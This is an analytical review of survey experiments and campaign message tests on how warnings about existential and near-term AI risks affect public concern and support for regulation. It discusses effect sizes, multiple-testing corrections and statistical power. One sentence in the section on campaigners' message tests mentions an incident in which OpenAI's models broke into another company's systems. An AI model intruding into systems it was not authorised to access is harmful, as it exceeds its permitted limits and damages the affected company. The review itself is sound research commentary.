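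In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. In a University of Zurich press release about the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that people are "much more worried" about present risks.

None of the three questions measured how worried people were. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and biased hiring a 90% chance may still worry more about extinction. AI systems already make biased decisions and help spread misinformation, so a well-informed person should rate these harms as more likely than extinction within ten years, even if they fear extinction more.

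The equal impact ratings are surprising, because American voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 18-scenario study rated existential risks as having a much higher impact than other risks. The wording may explain the difference. The top rating in that study was "catastrophic", while Hoes and Gilardi asked how "significant" the impact would be. Most people would call mass job losses extremely significant, but fewer would call them as catastrophic as human extinction.

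### What the existential headlines changed

The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings.

| Outcome | Experiment and scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
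| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A rise of a quarter of a point is small. The average on a five-point scale rises by 0.25 if 25 people in every 100 move up one step and the others don't change, or if about six in every 100 jump from the bottom of the scale to the top. Relative to the length of the scale, the rise of 0.31 on June's ten-point scale is about half as large.

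Hoes and Gilardi conclude that existential headlines increase concern about catastrophic risks, but the effects they cite are all on the awkward capability question. The article's main text doesn't report how the headlines affected the perceived likelihood or impact of an existential catastrophe. Participants may have decided that AI is more powerful than they had realised without thinking that a catastrophe in the next ten years is any more likely.

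### Adjusting for many tests

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. That threshold works reasonably well for one test, but Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If the headlines had affected nothing, about one test in 20 would have come out significant by chance, giving three or four false positives. In the May experiment, with 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 75%.

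An adjusted p-value corrects for the number of hypotheses tested. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It would turn the 0.03 for likelihood in May into 0.03 × 27 = 0.81. Hoes and Gilardi report 0.37, so they used a milder method. They don't name it in the article's main text, but the figures are consistent with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. In outline, this method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If the 0.04 in June was the fourth smallest of 24, it would become 0.04 × 24 ÷ 4 = 0.24, close to the reported 0.25.

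Seven of the ten results in the table are significant before the adjustment, and three are significant after it. Two of these three are the rises in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm on the five-point scale, so that effect is fairly secure. The third is February's rise of 0.18 in AI's perceived capability to cause *immediate* harm. This is the opposite of what distraction would produce, and it may mean that reading about one danger made people more suspicious of AI in general. But the June rise was only 0.12 and was no longer significant after the adjustment.

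The 0.42 fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms just misses significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The narrow miss deserves little weight, because the same data would have given 0.049 under the Benjamini–Hochberg method if Hoes and Gilardi had left out one of their weaker hypotheses in May.

The adjustment also protects only against false positives, and it makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. It is therefore the right precaution for anyone claiming that headlines change opinions, but a poor basis for claiming that distraction doesn't happen.

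### How much distraction the experiments rule out

The article's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms, but the more cautious wording used elsewhere is better supported. The results section reports no *consistent* evidence of distraction, and Hoes says in the press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

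May's fall in perceived impact matters because the distraction hypothesis predicts it. People who find bias trivial next to extinction would think bias matters less, even if they still believed it was just as common and AI just as capable of it. The impact question comes closest to measuring how much people think bias matters. Relative to the length of the scale, the fall was about two-thirds the size of the article's main positive finding, February's rise in perceived capability to cause existential harm.

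June's experiment is good evidence against a fall that large. It had 60% more participants and found a rise of 0.11 points. Judging by the p-value, the margin of error was about 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. A rough average of the May and June results is a fall of about 0.15 points, consistent with both no effect and a fall of about 0.35. Five headlines therefore did not make people dismiss immediate harms, but they may have made those harms seem slightly less important.

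The May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences in design may have contributed. Half of May's participants were in Britain, and they may have responded differently. Each participant in May also rated only one statement about existential risks, whereas everyone in June, including the control group, rated all of them. Rating several statements about catastrophe could itself make bias seem trivial. If it did, June's control group was partly "distracted" too, and the comparison would understate the headlines' effect.

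Ratings are also a lenient test because participants can give both extinction and bias higher scores, whereas governments and newspapers often have to prioritize one over the other. Rankings would force participants to make the same choice. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings of impact, and in May of likelihood as well, but the article's main text doesn't report them. It also doesn't report whether the headlines affected how important people thought other societal issues were. The reported effects are all from the existential headlines, so they don't show whether reading about bias and deepfakes makes people take extinction less seriously.

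### The unreported result on regulation

In May, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance and policies. That result would be the most useful for judging whether a briefing about long-term dangers changes support for regulation, but neither the article's main text nor the press release includes it. The researchers measured willingness to support or sign a petition for responsible AI development too, and both texts omit whether the headlines increased it. The data and code are in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others can analyse them.

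If the May experiment found no significant change in support for governance, that would be weak evidence that the headlines made no difference. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, a rise of a quarter of a point would be about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if the whole link between perceived risk and support for slowing AI in the AIMS survey were causal, the headlines would raise support by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With about 750 people in each group, the experiment would detect an effect that small only about half the time, and less often after adjusting for its other 26 tests.

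### Whether months of coverage could distract people

Participants read five headlines and answered questions right afterwards. A person who follows the news may read about AI and extinction every week for a year, and those stories could gradually draw their attention away from others. The questions also reminded participants of immediate harms, a reminder that ordinary readers don't get.

Research on climate change offers a partial parallel. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that people worried less about climate change, and discussed it less online, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and another found that people worry less about it during armed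 conflicts.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The pandemic had dominated the news for months by the second survey, yet they found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen. Participants identified climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19. The pandemic was a much longer and more intense exposure to an immediate threat than any researcher could create with headlines. But everyone in Britain lived through it, so the study had no control group, and concern about climate change might have risen without the pandemic.

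The comparison with AI is also imperfect. In the pandemic, an immediate threat, COVID-19, competed with a long-term one, climate change, while the distraction hypothesis is about a long-term threat displacing immediate ones. COVID-19 and climate change are also largely unrelated, whereas extinction and biased hiring are both reasons to distrust the same technology and companies, so worry about one could more easily spread to the other.

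In YouGov's polls of Americans, concern about extinction and the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society both rose between late 2024 and June 2025. This fits the idea that worries about AI rise together. If fear of extinction strongly displaced other worries, we would not expect both to rise at the same time. But other events in those months may have raised both, and some of those who expected a negative effect on society may have been thinking of extinction.

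News coverage of extinction risk can displace other worries about AI only if it crowds out other stories about AI, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. The Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* summarises a commentary by Gilardi and others, who found that the number of news articles about AI surged in 2023 and that 46% of those on generative AI were negative. When total coverage grows that fast, stories about extinction and stories about deepfakes can both become more common.

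*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with the research papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The news articles put more emphasis on tangible harms to society. Misuse of AI ranked second among the risks in the news and third in the research papers, and misinformation was also more prominent in the news. The press therefore doesn't seem preoccupied with superintelligence, but a comparison of journalists with researchers can't show whether journalists would have written even more about present harms if nobody had warned of extinction.

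Similar evidence comes from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in existential risk from AI. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of its posts, finds that discussion shifted towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and shifted again, though less, after GPT-4. Most users wrote about the whole range of risks, so the forum didn't split into rival camps. These users are presumably the people most likely to be distracted from immediate harms by existential risk, but they are also more interested in AI than most newspaper readers or legislators, and have more time to write about all its risks.

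### Attention in companies, funding and parliaments

Many critics worried less about public opinion than about what powerful people did. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused corporate AI laboratories of producing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Kayser-Bril made a similar accusation in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch in April 2026. He writes that cigarette makers in the 1950s called for more research when scientists found that smoking was harmful, whereas AI companies defend themselves by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

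Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test these accusations. In their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) read the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but think that questions about funding, expertise, regulatory attention and who sets institutions' agendas remain open. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Such a gap could open without any change in public opinion.

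The observational evidence against institutional distraction is mostly about whether work on present harms continued after warnings about extinction became prominent. Swoboda and colleagues discuss how this work might have suffered.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk also grew. Swoboda and colleagues plausibly think that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that more investment in AI could pay for work on current problems as well as future ones.

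When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". This present harm clearly got the company's attention, but it was also a widely reported embarrassment. Companies may find it easier to neglect harms that don't embarrass anyone important. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They infer that OpenAI was trying to restrict discussion of all harms, not to promote talk of extinction. But a company could warn the public about distant dangers while keeping employees quiet about its own products.

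President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement, which suggests that existential risk had not taken up all of politicians' attention. The British government's AI Safety Summit did emphasise existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss.

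Reportedly, Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on current harms continued to receive funding.

This is reasonable evidence that work on present harms did not collapse. It is little evidence on the point critics dispute, which is whether there would have been more of that work without the warnings about extinction. Searches about bias could have risen because interest in AI surged, but still risen less than they would have without those warnings. A grant to an ethics organisation might also have been larger without them.

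A speaker can also give one danger more attention without ignoring the other. In the House of Lords debate *AI Systems* in January, Cass (2026) said she shared another peer's concern about the effect of chatbots on children's well-being, but was "even more worried" about superintelligence. Supporters of the distraction hypothesis could point to her ranking, and opponents could reply that she raised both dangers in one speech. If Parliament later had time for only one bill, her ranking would matter more than the fact that she mentioned both.

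Some choices do require ranking long-term risks against immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of an AI developer deciding whether to spend effort removing biased and toxic material from training data. Someone concerned about current harms might prioritize this, while someone concerned about extinction might think it would do nothing to keep a future system under control.

A better test of institutional distraction would measure shares instead of totals. Researchers could measure the share of committee time, grant money and regulators' staff that went to each kind of risk before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare countries where the statement got a lot of coverage with countries where it got little. The release of ChatGPT six months earlier would still complicate the comparison, but if the share for present harms fell mainly in the countries with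 heavy coverage, that would be much better evidence of distraction than quotations from worried politicians.

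## Experiments that measure support for regulation after a briefing

Reading about AI's dangers makes people more supportive of regulating it, though usually only slightly. Researchers have found this effect both with texts about catastrophe and with texts about more immediate harms, but nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two. Hoes and Gilardi's May 2024 experiment had the right design for this comparison, but the main text of their article doesn't report the effect on support for AI governance. The next best evidence comes from separate experiments that each tested one kind of warning.

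### Fear, hope and a federal regulator

A master's student at the University of Oxford ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a briefing on loss of control. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. One article covered only the risks, to arouse fear, another described promising work on reducing them, to give hope, and the third moved from fear to hope.

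The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Readers of the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

Participants also said whether they would support an FDA-style federal agency for AI, a question borrowed from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. All three articles raised support, and the differences among them weren't significant. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, although that article raised perceived risk the least. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development.

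Fear was associated with more support for both the agency and the pause, while hope was associated with less support for the pause. The hopeful article seems to have made up for arousing less fear because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective. Even frightened people have little reason to want a regulator they expect to fail. People who read that safety work is going well may see less need to stop AI development altogether, which would explain why hope increased support for the agency but reduced it for the pause.

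Party differences also suggest that fear of AI isn't enough to make people support regulation. The student reported that Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less, perhaps because they expected less of a federal agency.

The explanation about effectiveness is plausible but unproven. The student randomly assigned the articles, but not the belief that regulation would work, and people who already like regulation probably think it works. A better test would add a paragraph about a successful regulator to half the copies of each article. There was also only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference in the writing could have affected the answers. The student later admitted to testing too many things without robust hypotheses. Because every article warned of both misuse and loss of control, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two warnings.

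Two studies without control groups provide weak evidence in the same direction. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that its 500 Dutch and American participants saw institutions as important in addressing existential threats and might favour regulation or prohibition. In *Effective AI Outreach*, 32% of participants said the reading had made them "much more supportive" of federal rules.

### Warnings about harms closer to hand

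Georgia State University funded a larger experiment in May 2024, with about 3,000 Americans. One group read a mock news article on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of about the same length on AI's risks in the same areas, including serious errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else.

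On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points (p = 0.008). The first effect was about three times as large as the second. The article also raised agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, by 0.31 points. This is close to the idea behind preventive regulation, though people could agree with the statement without wanting a law to require it.

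The article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points but didn't significantly reduce support for regulation. This fits the pattern in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey.

The effect on support for regulation is less certain because the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, while the control group had no article to skim. The remaining readers may have been more conscientious than the control group, and conscientious people may favour regulation more. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because readers of the article about benefits went through the same filter and didn't become clearly more supportive of regulation.

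A very short warning may have little effect. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, some participants read a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity." Of these, 55% supported the development of AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read the sentence.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, focused on a single harm, AI's use of energy, in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. In their negative text, they warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. In their positive text, they described how AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050. Whether the information was attributed to a scientist or a news outlet made almost no difference.

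The researchers then asked about stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100. The control group averaged about 42. The negative text raised support by 5.4 points (p = 0.027), and the positive text lowered it by 4.2 (p = 0.069). The abstract presents both as findings, but the fall is not significant, and the evidence for the rise is weaker than its p-value suggests. Both p-values are one-sided, so they count only chance results in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value for the rise would be about 0.054. Brodeur and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which is a fair reason to use one-sided tests. The gap of nearly ten points between the two texts is much harder to attribute to chance, so what people read about AI's energy use seems to affect their support for regulation.

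As in the Georgia State experiment, opinions of AI changed more than support for regulation. The negative text lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, more than five times the rise in support for regulation. Although the text mentioned only energy and emissions, it also lowered their rating of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points, so worry about one harm can apparently spread to AI as a whole.

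*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on job losses, run in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a statement by an invented politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI, and a control group read no statement. In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

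The pessimistic politician also promised to protect workers, so some of the 6.7 points may come from that promise rather than the warning. The word "intervene" is also vague, and the results were less clear when people chose from a list of policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, such as stronger regulation of AI, possibly because reading any political statement about AI brings regulation to mind.

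### Parents who wanted a ban but would still pay

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change. The researchers told 993 American parents of teenagers that AI helps students with writing and language tasks. About half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for learning scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. Of these parents, 57% said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% of the others.

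Yet the warning had virtually no effect on how much parents would pay for an AI subscription for their own child. Bursztyn and colleagues explain this as a rat race, in which a parent may want AI kept away from all students but not want their own child to be the only one without it. Parents were willing to pay more than 60% more in scenarios where 80% of other teenagers used AI than in scenarios where 20% did. In a later experiment, stronger evidence of risk reduced what parents would pay, but they still offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

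The effect on support for a ban may have been large because the parents had a personal stake, the warning gave a specific number, and the ban would directly prevent the harm. Warnings about loss of control usually lack at least the first two.

The table puts the results on a common scale. The standard deviations for the Georgia State and environmental experiments are estimates from the reported p-values and group sizes.

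| Experiment | Danger in the briefing | Measure | Rise in support | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Catastrophe from misuse or loss of control | Federal agency | Significant for all three articles | Probably at least 0.16 |
| Georgia State | Errors, surveillance, harm to jobs and education | Importance of federal regulation | 0.21 on a 1–7 scale | About 0.12 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Energy use and emissions | Stricter environmental regulation | 5.4 on a −100 to 100 scale | About 0.11 |
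| Battiston and colleagues | Lost jobs and worse working conditions | Any political intervention | 6.7 percentage points | About 0.14 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Weaker reasoning skills | No AI for any student | 13 percentage points | About 0.26 |

The Oxford figure is a minimum because a difference between two groups of 300 has to be about that large to be statistically significant. For the same reason, small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so the true effect may be smaller. The experiments used different questions, samples and control groups, so the table can't show which danger persuades people most. But it gives some reason to doubt that warnings about catastrophe are much less effective than warnings about nearer harms.

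### Making a distant danger feel close

Warnings about long-term dangers may be less effective because the dangers seem remote from readers' lives. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested a way to address this, using two subjects unrelated to AI risk. Participants wrote a story about their own life after an event, with an AI system suggesting details. In one experiment, cuts to training grants led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life.

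The comparison groups read an expert-written story on the same issue or wrote about something unrelated. Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But support for the related policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, and by 0.54 for satellites, so making a risk feel close doesn't guarantee much more support for acting on it.

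Prior knowledge may partly explain this. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. Among those who knew more, the effect was close to zero. If AI is similar, a vivid story about loss of control would most affect people who have heard little about the danger, and the number of such people is falling every year.

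### Margins of error and ceilings

The Oxford experiment found no significant difference among its three articles in support for a federal agency, but it could have missed quite a large one. With 300 people per group and about 70% support, the share in Rethink Priorities' poll, each percentage would have a standard error (its typical chance variation from sample to sample) of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300), or about 2.6 points. The difference between two groups would have a standard error of √(2.6² + 2.6²), or about 3.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7 points.

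If 74% of one group and 78% of another supported the agency, the difference would be well within that margin, though a campaigner would still want to know whether it was real. The Oxford experiment has the same problem, although it compared average ratings, which may be somewhat more precise than percentages.

A direct comparison of long-term and near-term briefings would need far more people. If each kind raises support by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, the difference between them may be half that or less. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,300 people in each group, or 12,600 in total, which is more than took part in all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined.

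High initial support also limits how much a briefing can raise it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 86% already supported independent safety standards, so a briefing could add at most 14 points. It would probably add much less, because 9% were opposed and only about 5% gave no opinion.

The next table shows how much support for a rule would rise if a briefing persuaded one in five of the people who don't yet support it and no supporters changed their minds. The starting figures come from the Rethink Priorities and Quinnipiac polls. The last column gives the number of people a researcher would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

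| Rule | Support before | Support after | Rise | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on some AI development | 51% | 60.8% | 9.8 points | about 400 |
| Federal agency like the FDA | 70% | 76% | 6 points | about 860 |
| Independent safety standards | 86% | 88.8% | 2.8 points | about 2,200 |

The briefing is equally persuasive in all three cases, but an experiment with 300 people per group would probably detect only its effect on support for the pause. Researchers could easily conclude that the briefing increases support for a pause but not for safety standards.

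In Rethink Priorities' poll, more people were also undecided about the pause (20% were neutral and 4% didn't know) than about the agency (9%). This left more people to win over, which could be one reason the frightening article in the Oxford experiment stood out for its effect on support for the pause but not for the agency.

Researchers can leave more room for support to rise by asking how strongly people support a rule, or by making them give something up for it. After finding weak effects on support for science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced their two policy questions with seven sliders from 0 to 100, which included spending priorities and willingness to oppose cuts. They then found much larger effects, but they had also changed the subject from science funding to satellites, so the sliders may explain little of the increase. Forced choices leave even more room. When the AI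 Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban, so a briefing could in principle raise that figure by up to 79 points.

### How long the effect lasts

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. They found no remaining differences between the groups in their views on whether politicians should intervene (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy.

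The follow-up was about a quarter the size of the original survey. If its groups kept the same proportions, the margin of error on the difference between the pessimistic and control groups was about five points. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the original rise of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect of three points. The effect therefore probably shrank but may not have vanished.

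In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had collapsed. About 40% of participants also reported reading at least one article or blog post on automation or AI during that time. People in the control group could have seen the same warnings in the news, which would make the groups more alike even if nobody forgot the statement.

More of the effect lasted in Scott Alexander's 2016 experiment, where about two-thirds remained after a month. But his participants had read full essays, and he measured concern about AI, not support for regulation. Longer texts may have longer-lasting effects, or concern may outlast support for regulation. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

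The Oxford, Georgia State and environmental experiments all measured opinions soon after people finished reading, so there is hardly any evidence on whether a briefing about catastrophe affects support for regulation for longer than a day. If the effect fades within two months, a briefing could still matter just before a vote, but a campaign for a law that takes years to pass would have to keep repeating its message.

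### Whether respondents guess the answer wanted

Participants in these experiments could easily work out what was being studied. Brodeur and colleagues asked readers what the text said about AI's effect on the environment, and excluded anyone who couldn't name the study's two topics at the end. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people had to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before they could continue. These checks ensure that people have read the material, but they also emphasise its message, which may encourage people to answer in line with it.

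Some of the results are hard to explain that way. The politician's optimistic statement slightly raised support for constraints on technology companies, which should not have happened if participants had simply followed the politician's lead. The As-If Machine experiments used the same writing system for both topics but had very different effects on policy support. A participant eager to please would presumably have supported science funding as readily as satellite security.

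Paying for accurate answers is another safeguard. Bursztyn and colleagues paid a bonus for accurate estimates of AI's effect on students' skills, and parents who had read the warning gave estimates 0.43 standard deviations more negative than the others, so they apparently believed it. The question about a ban carried no bonus, so some parents could have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But parents who have come to believe that AI harms learning could also reasonably want it out of schools.

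Agreeing out of politeness takes more effort when people are asked to act rather than give an opinion. Battiston and colleagues offered participants petitions on the website Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The rest may have been sincere, because the link came at the end of the survey and following it took effort. The pessimistic statement, which had raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, had no significant effect on the intention to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered that intention by about three points. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any statement affected actual signing.

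Bottan and Preuss registered the experiment *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* in June 2026. Participants watch a video on technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or, in the control group, an unrelated economic theorem. Before the later questions, half of the participants also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools". Comparing the two halves should show how much a simple reminder of AI changes support for regulating it. The registry lists no results. With 1,500 participants, or about 500 per video, the experiment would detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations only about half the time.

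## Message tests by campaigners and consultants

Campaigners and their consultants often test messages before paying to spread them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, messages about jobs, children and copyright did better than messages about extinction or runaway AI. But an account of a real incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems seemed to make future dangers more believable than warnings from AI executives had. None of the organisations behind these tests has published an estimate of how much a message changes support for regulation, so their results are better evidence of which arguments people like than of which ones change their minds.

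### How a MaxDiff test ranks messages

The Seismic Foundation worked with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to test which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages of similar length for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025.

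The survey used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), which ranks messages by having people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling from a small set. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. Each respondent therefore saw 60 messages, counting repeats, so each message appeared an average of about 3.3 times per respondent and about 3,543 times across the sample.

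The simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times a message was picked as best minus the number of times it was picked as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. The figures in this table are invented.

| Message | Appearances | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular message | 3,543 | 1,417 (40%) | 532 (15%) | +25 |
| A middling message | 3,543 | 886 (25%) | 886 (25%) | 0 |
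| An unpopular message | 3,543 | 638 (18%) | 1,346 (38%) | −20 |

If people picked at random, they would choose each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, so every message would score zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also interpret a zero in their own scores to mean that people picked a message as best about as often as worst.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, with similar scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

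Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract states that it did worst "across all demographics". Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did better than two immediate harms, inequality and mental health, but Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised its score. The ranking is at least as consistent with Quinnipiac's finding that people fear misuse more than autonomous AI as it is with a preference for near dangers over distant ones.

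Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so chance should move its score by only a few points. The averages for the six themes are less reliable because a single sentence can shift them. The mental health theme scored low mainly because of a line about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged zero, so the theme's average was a third of that line's score. A clumsy sentence about extinction could have lowered the existential theme's average in the same way, and the people who wrote the messages were arguing against using that theme.

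### Whether campaigns should lead with everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should begin with harms people already care about, such as lost jobs and dangers to children, and link them to broad rules. A campaign about chatbots and suicide, for example, could demand safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules might also help prevent a catastrophe. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting political agenda.

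Fear of extinction hasn't made AI a priority for voters. In the 2026 poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only roughly 7% of that group, or about 2% of all voters, listed AI as one of their two top issues. That is barely higher than the 6% of all voters who listed it. Worry about jobs, which was widespread in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, hasn't made AI a priority either.

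The MaxDiff test can't show whether the strategy would work, because it only compares messages with each other. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 messages' scores must add up to zero, and some theme has to come last. If every message raised support for safety testing by ten points, the scores could be the same as if none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure support for regulation before or after people read the messages.

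People may also pick a message because they already agree with it, as they may have done with the argument about music in the AI Impacts polls. A message about jobs could win a MaxDiff test for the same reason without changing many opinions.

An average can also hide a small group whom a message moves strongly. Suppose 1,000 people receive a petition about extinction. Most dislike it, but 60 find it alarming and sign. Another 1,000 receive a petition about jobs, which nearly all of them find reasonable, and 30 sign. A MaxDiff test would rank jobs far higher, although the extinction petition collected twice as many signatures. This matters because Trippenbach and colleagues want to target two segments of the public that are unusually likely to take civic action. They describe one, the "World Guardians", as people who already think about AI's existential risks.

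Their own focus groups also cast doubt on jobs as the theme most likely to make people act, though it scored highest in the test. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Children may be a better subject for a campaign, since parents can't protect them from a harmful chatbot by retraining, and participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after using one.

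The hardest part of the strategy is turning concern about everyday harms into support for rules that would also prevent a loss of control. People worried about jobs may only want jobs protected, a possibility the German and Spanish surveys also raised. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban, or provoke opponents into dismissing AI risk as a moral panic. They call it plausible that concern would spread to catastrophic risk, but they haven't tested this. The Oxford experiment suggests that appealing directly to fear of catastrophe may also work.

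A better test would be a survey experiment that compares how messages about jobs and loss of control affect support for the same safety rules. Campaigners could also send each message to a random part of a mailing list and count how many recipients in each group contact their representatives.

### A British message about runaway AI

*UK Compass* reports the results of a dial test, in which people rate a message moment by moment as they hear it. Focus groups often use this method, but two research organisations, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used it in a December 2025 survey of British adults, with a weighted sample of 2,774. Respondents heard five recorded messages about AI policy and moved a dial between 0 and 100, with 50 as neutral, to show how persuasive they found each one. Afterwards, they gave each message a considered rating.

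The message most closely related to loss of control, which called for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now, did worst in the dial test. Ten seconds in, its average rating was 53.9, while the other four messages were all above 61. It finished at 66.1, again the lowest, and its average briefly fell just below neutral after the recording ended.

A message about innovation and growth did well in the dial ratings but got the lowest score (67.1) when people rated the messages on reflection. A message that people need time to absorb is a poor choice for a short advertisement, but it may suit an article or a public meeting.

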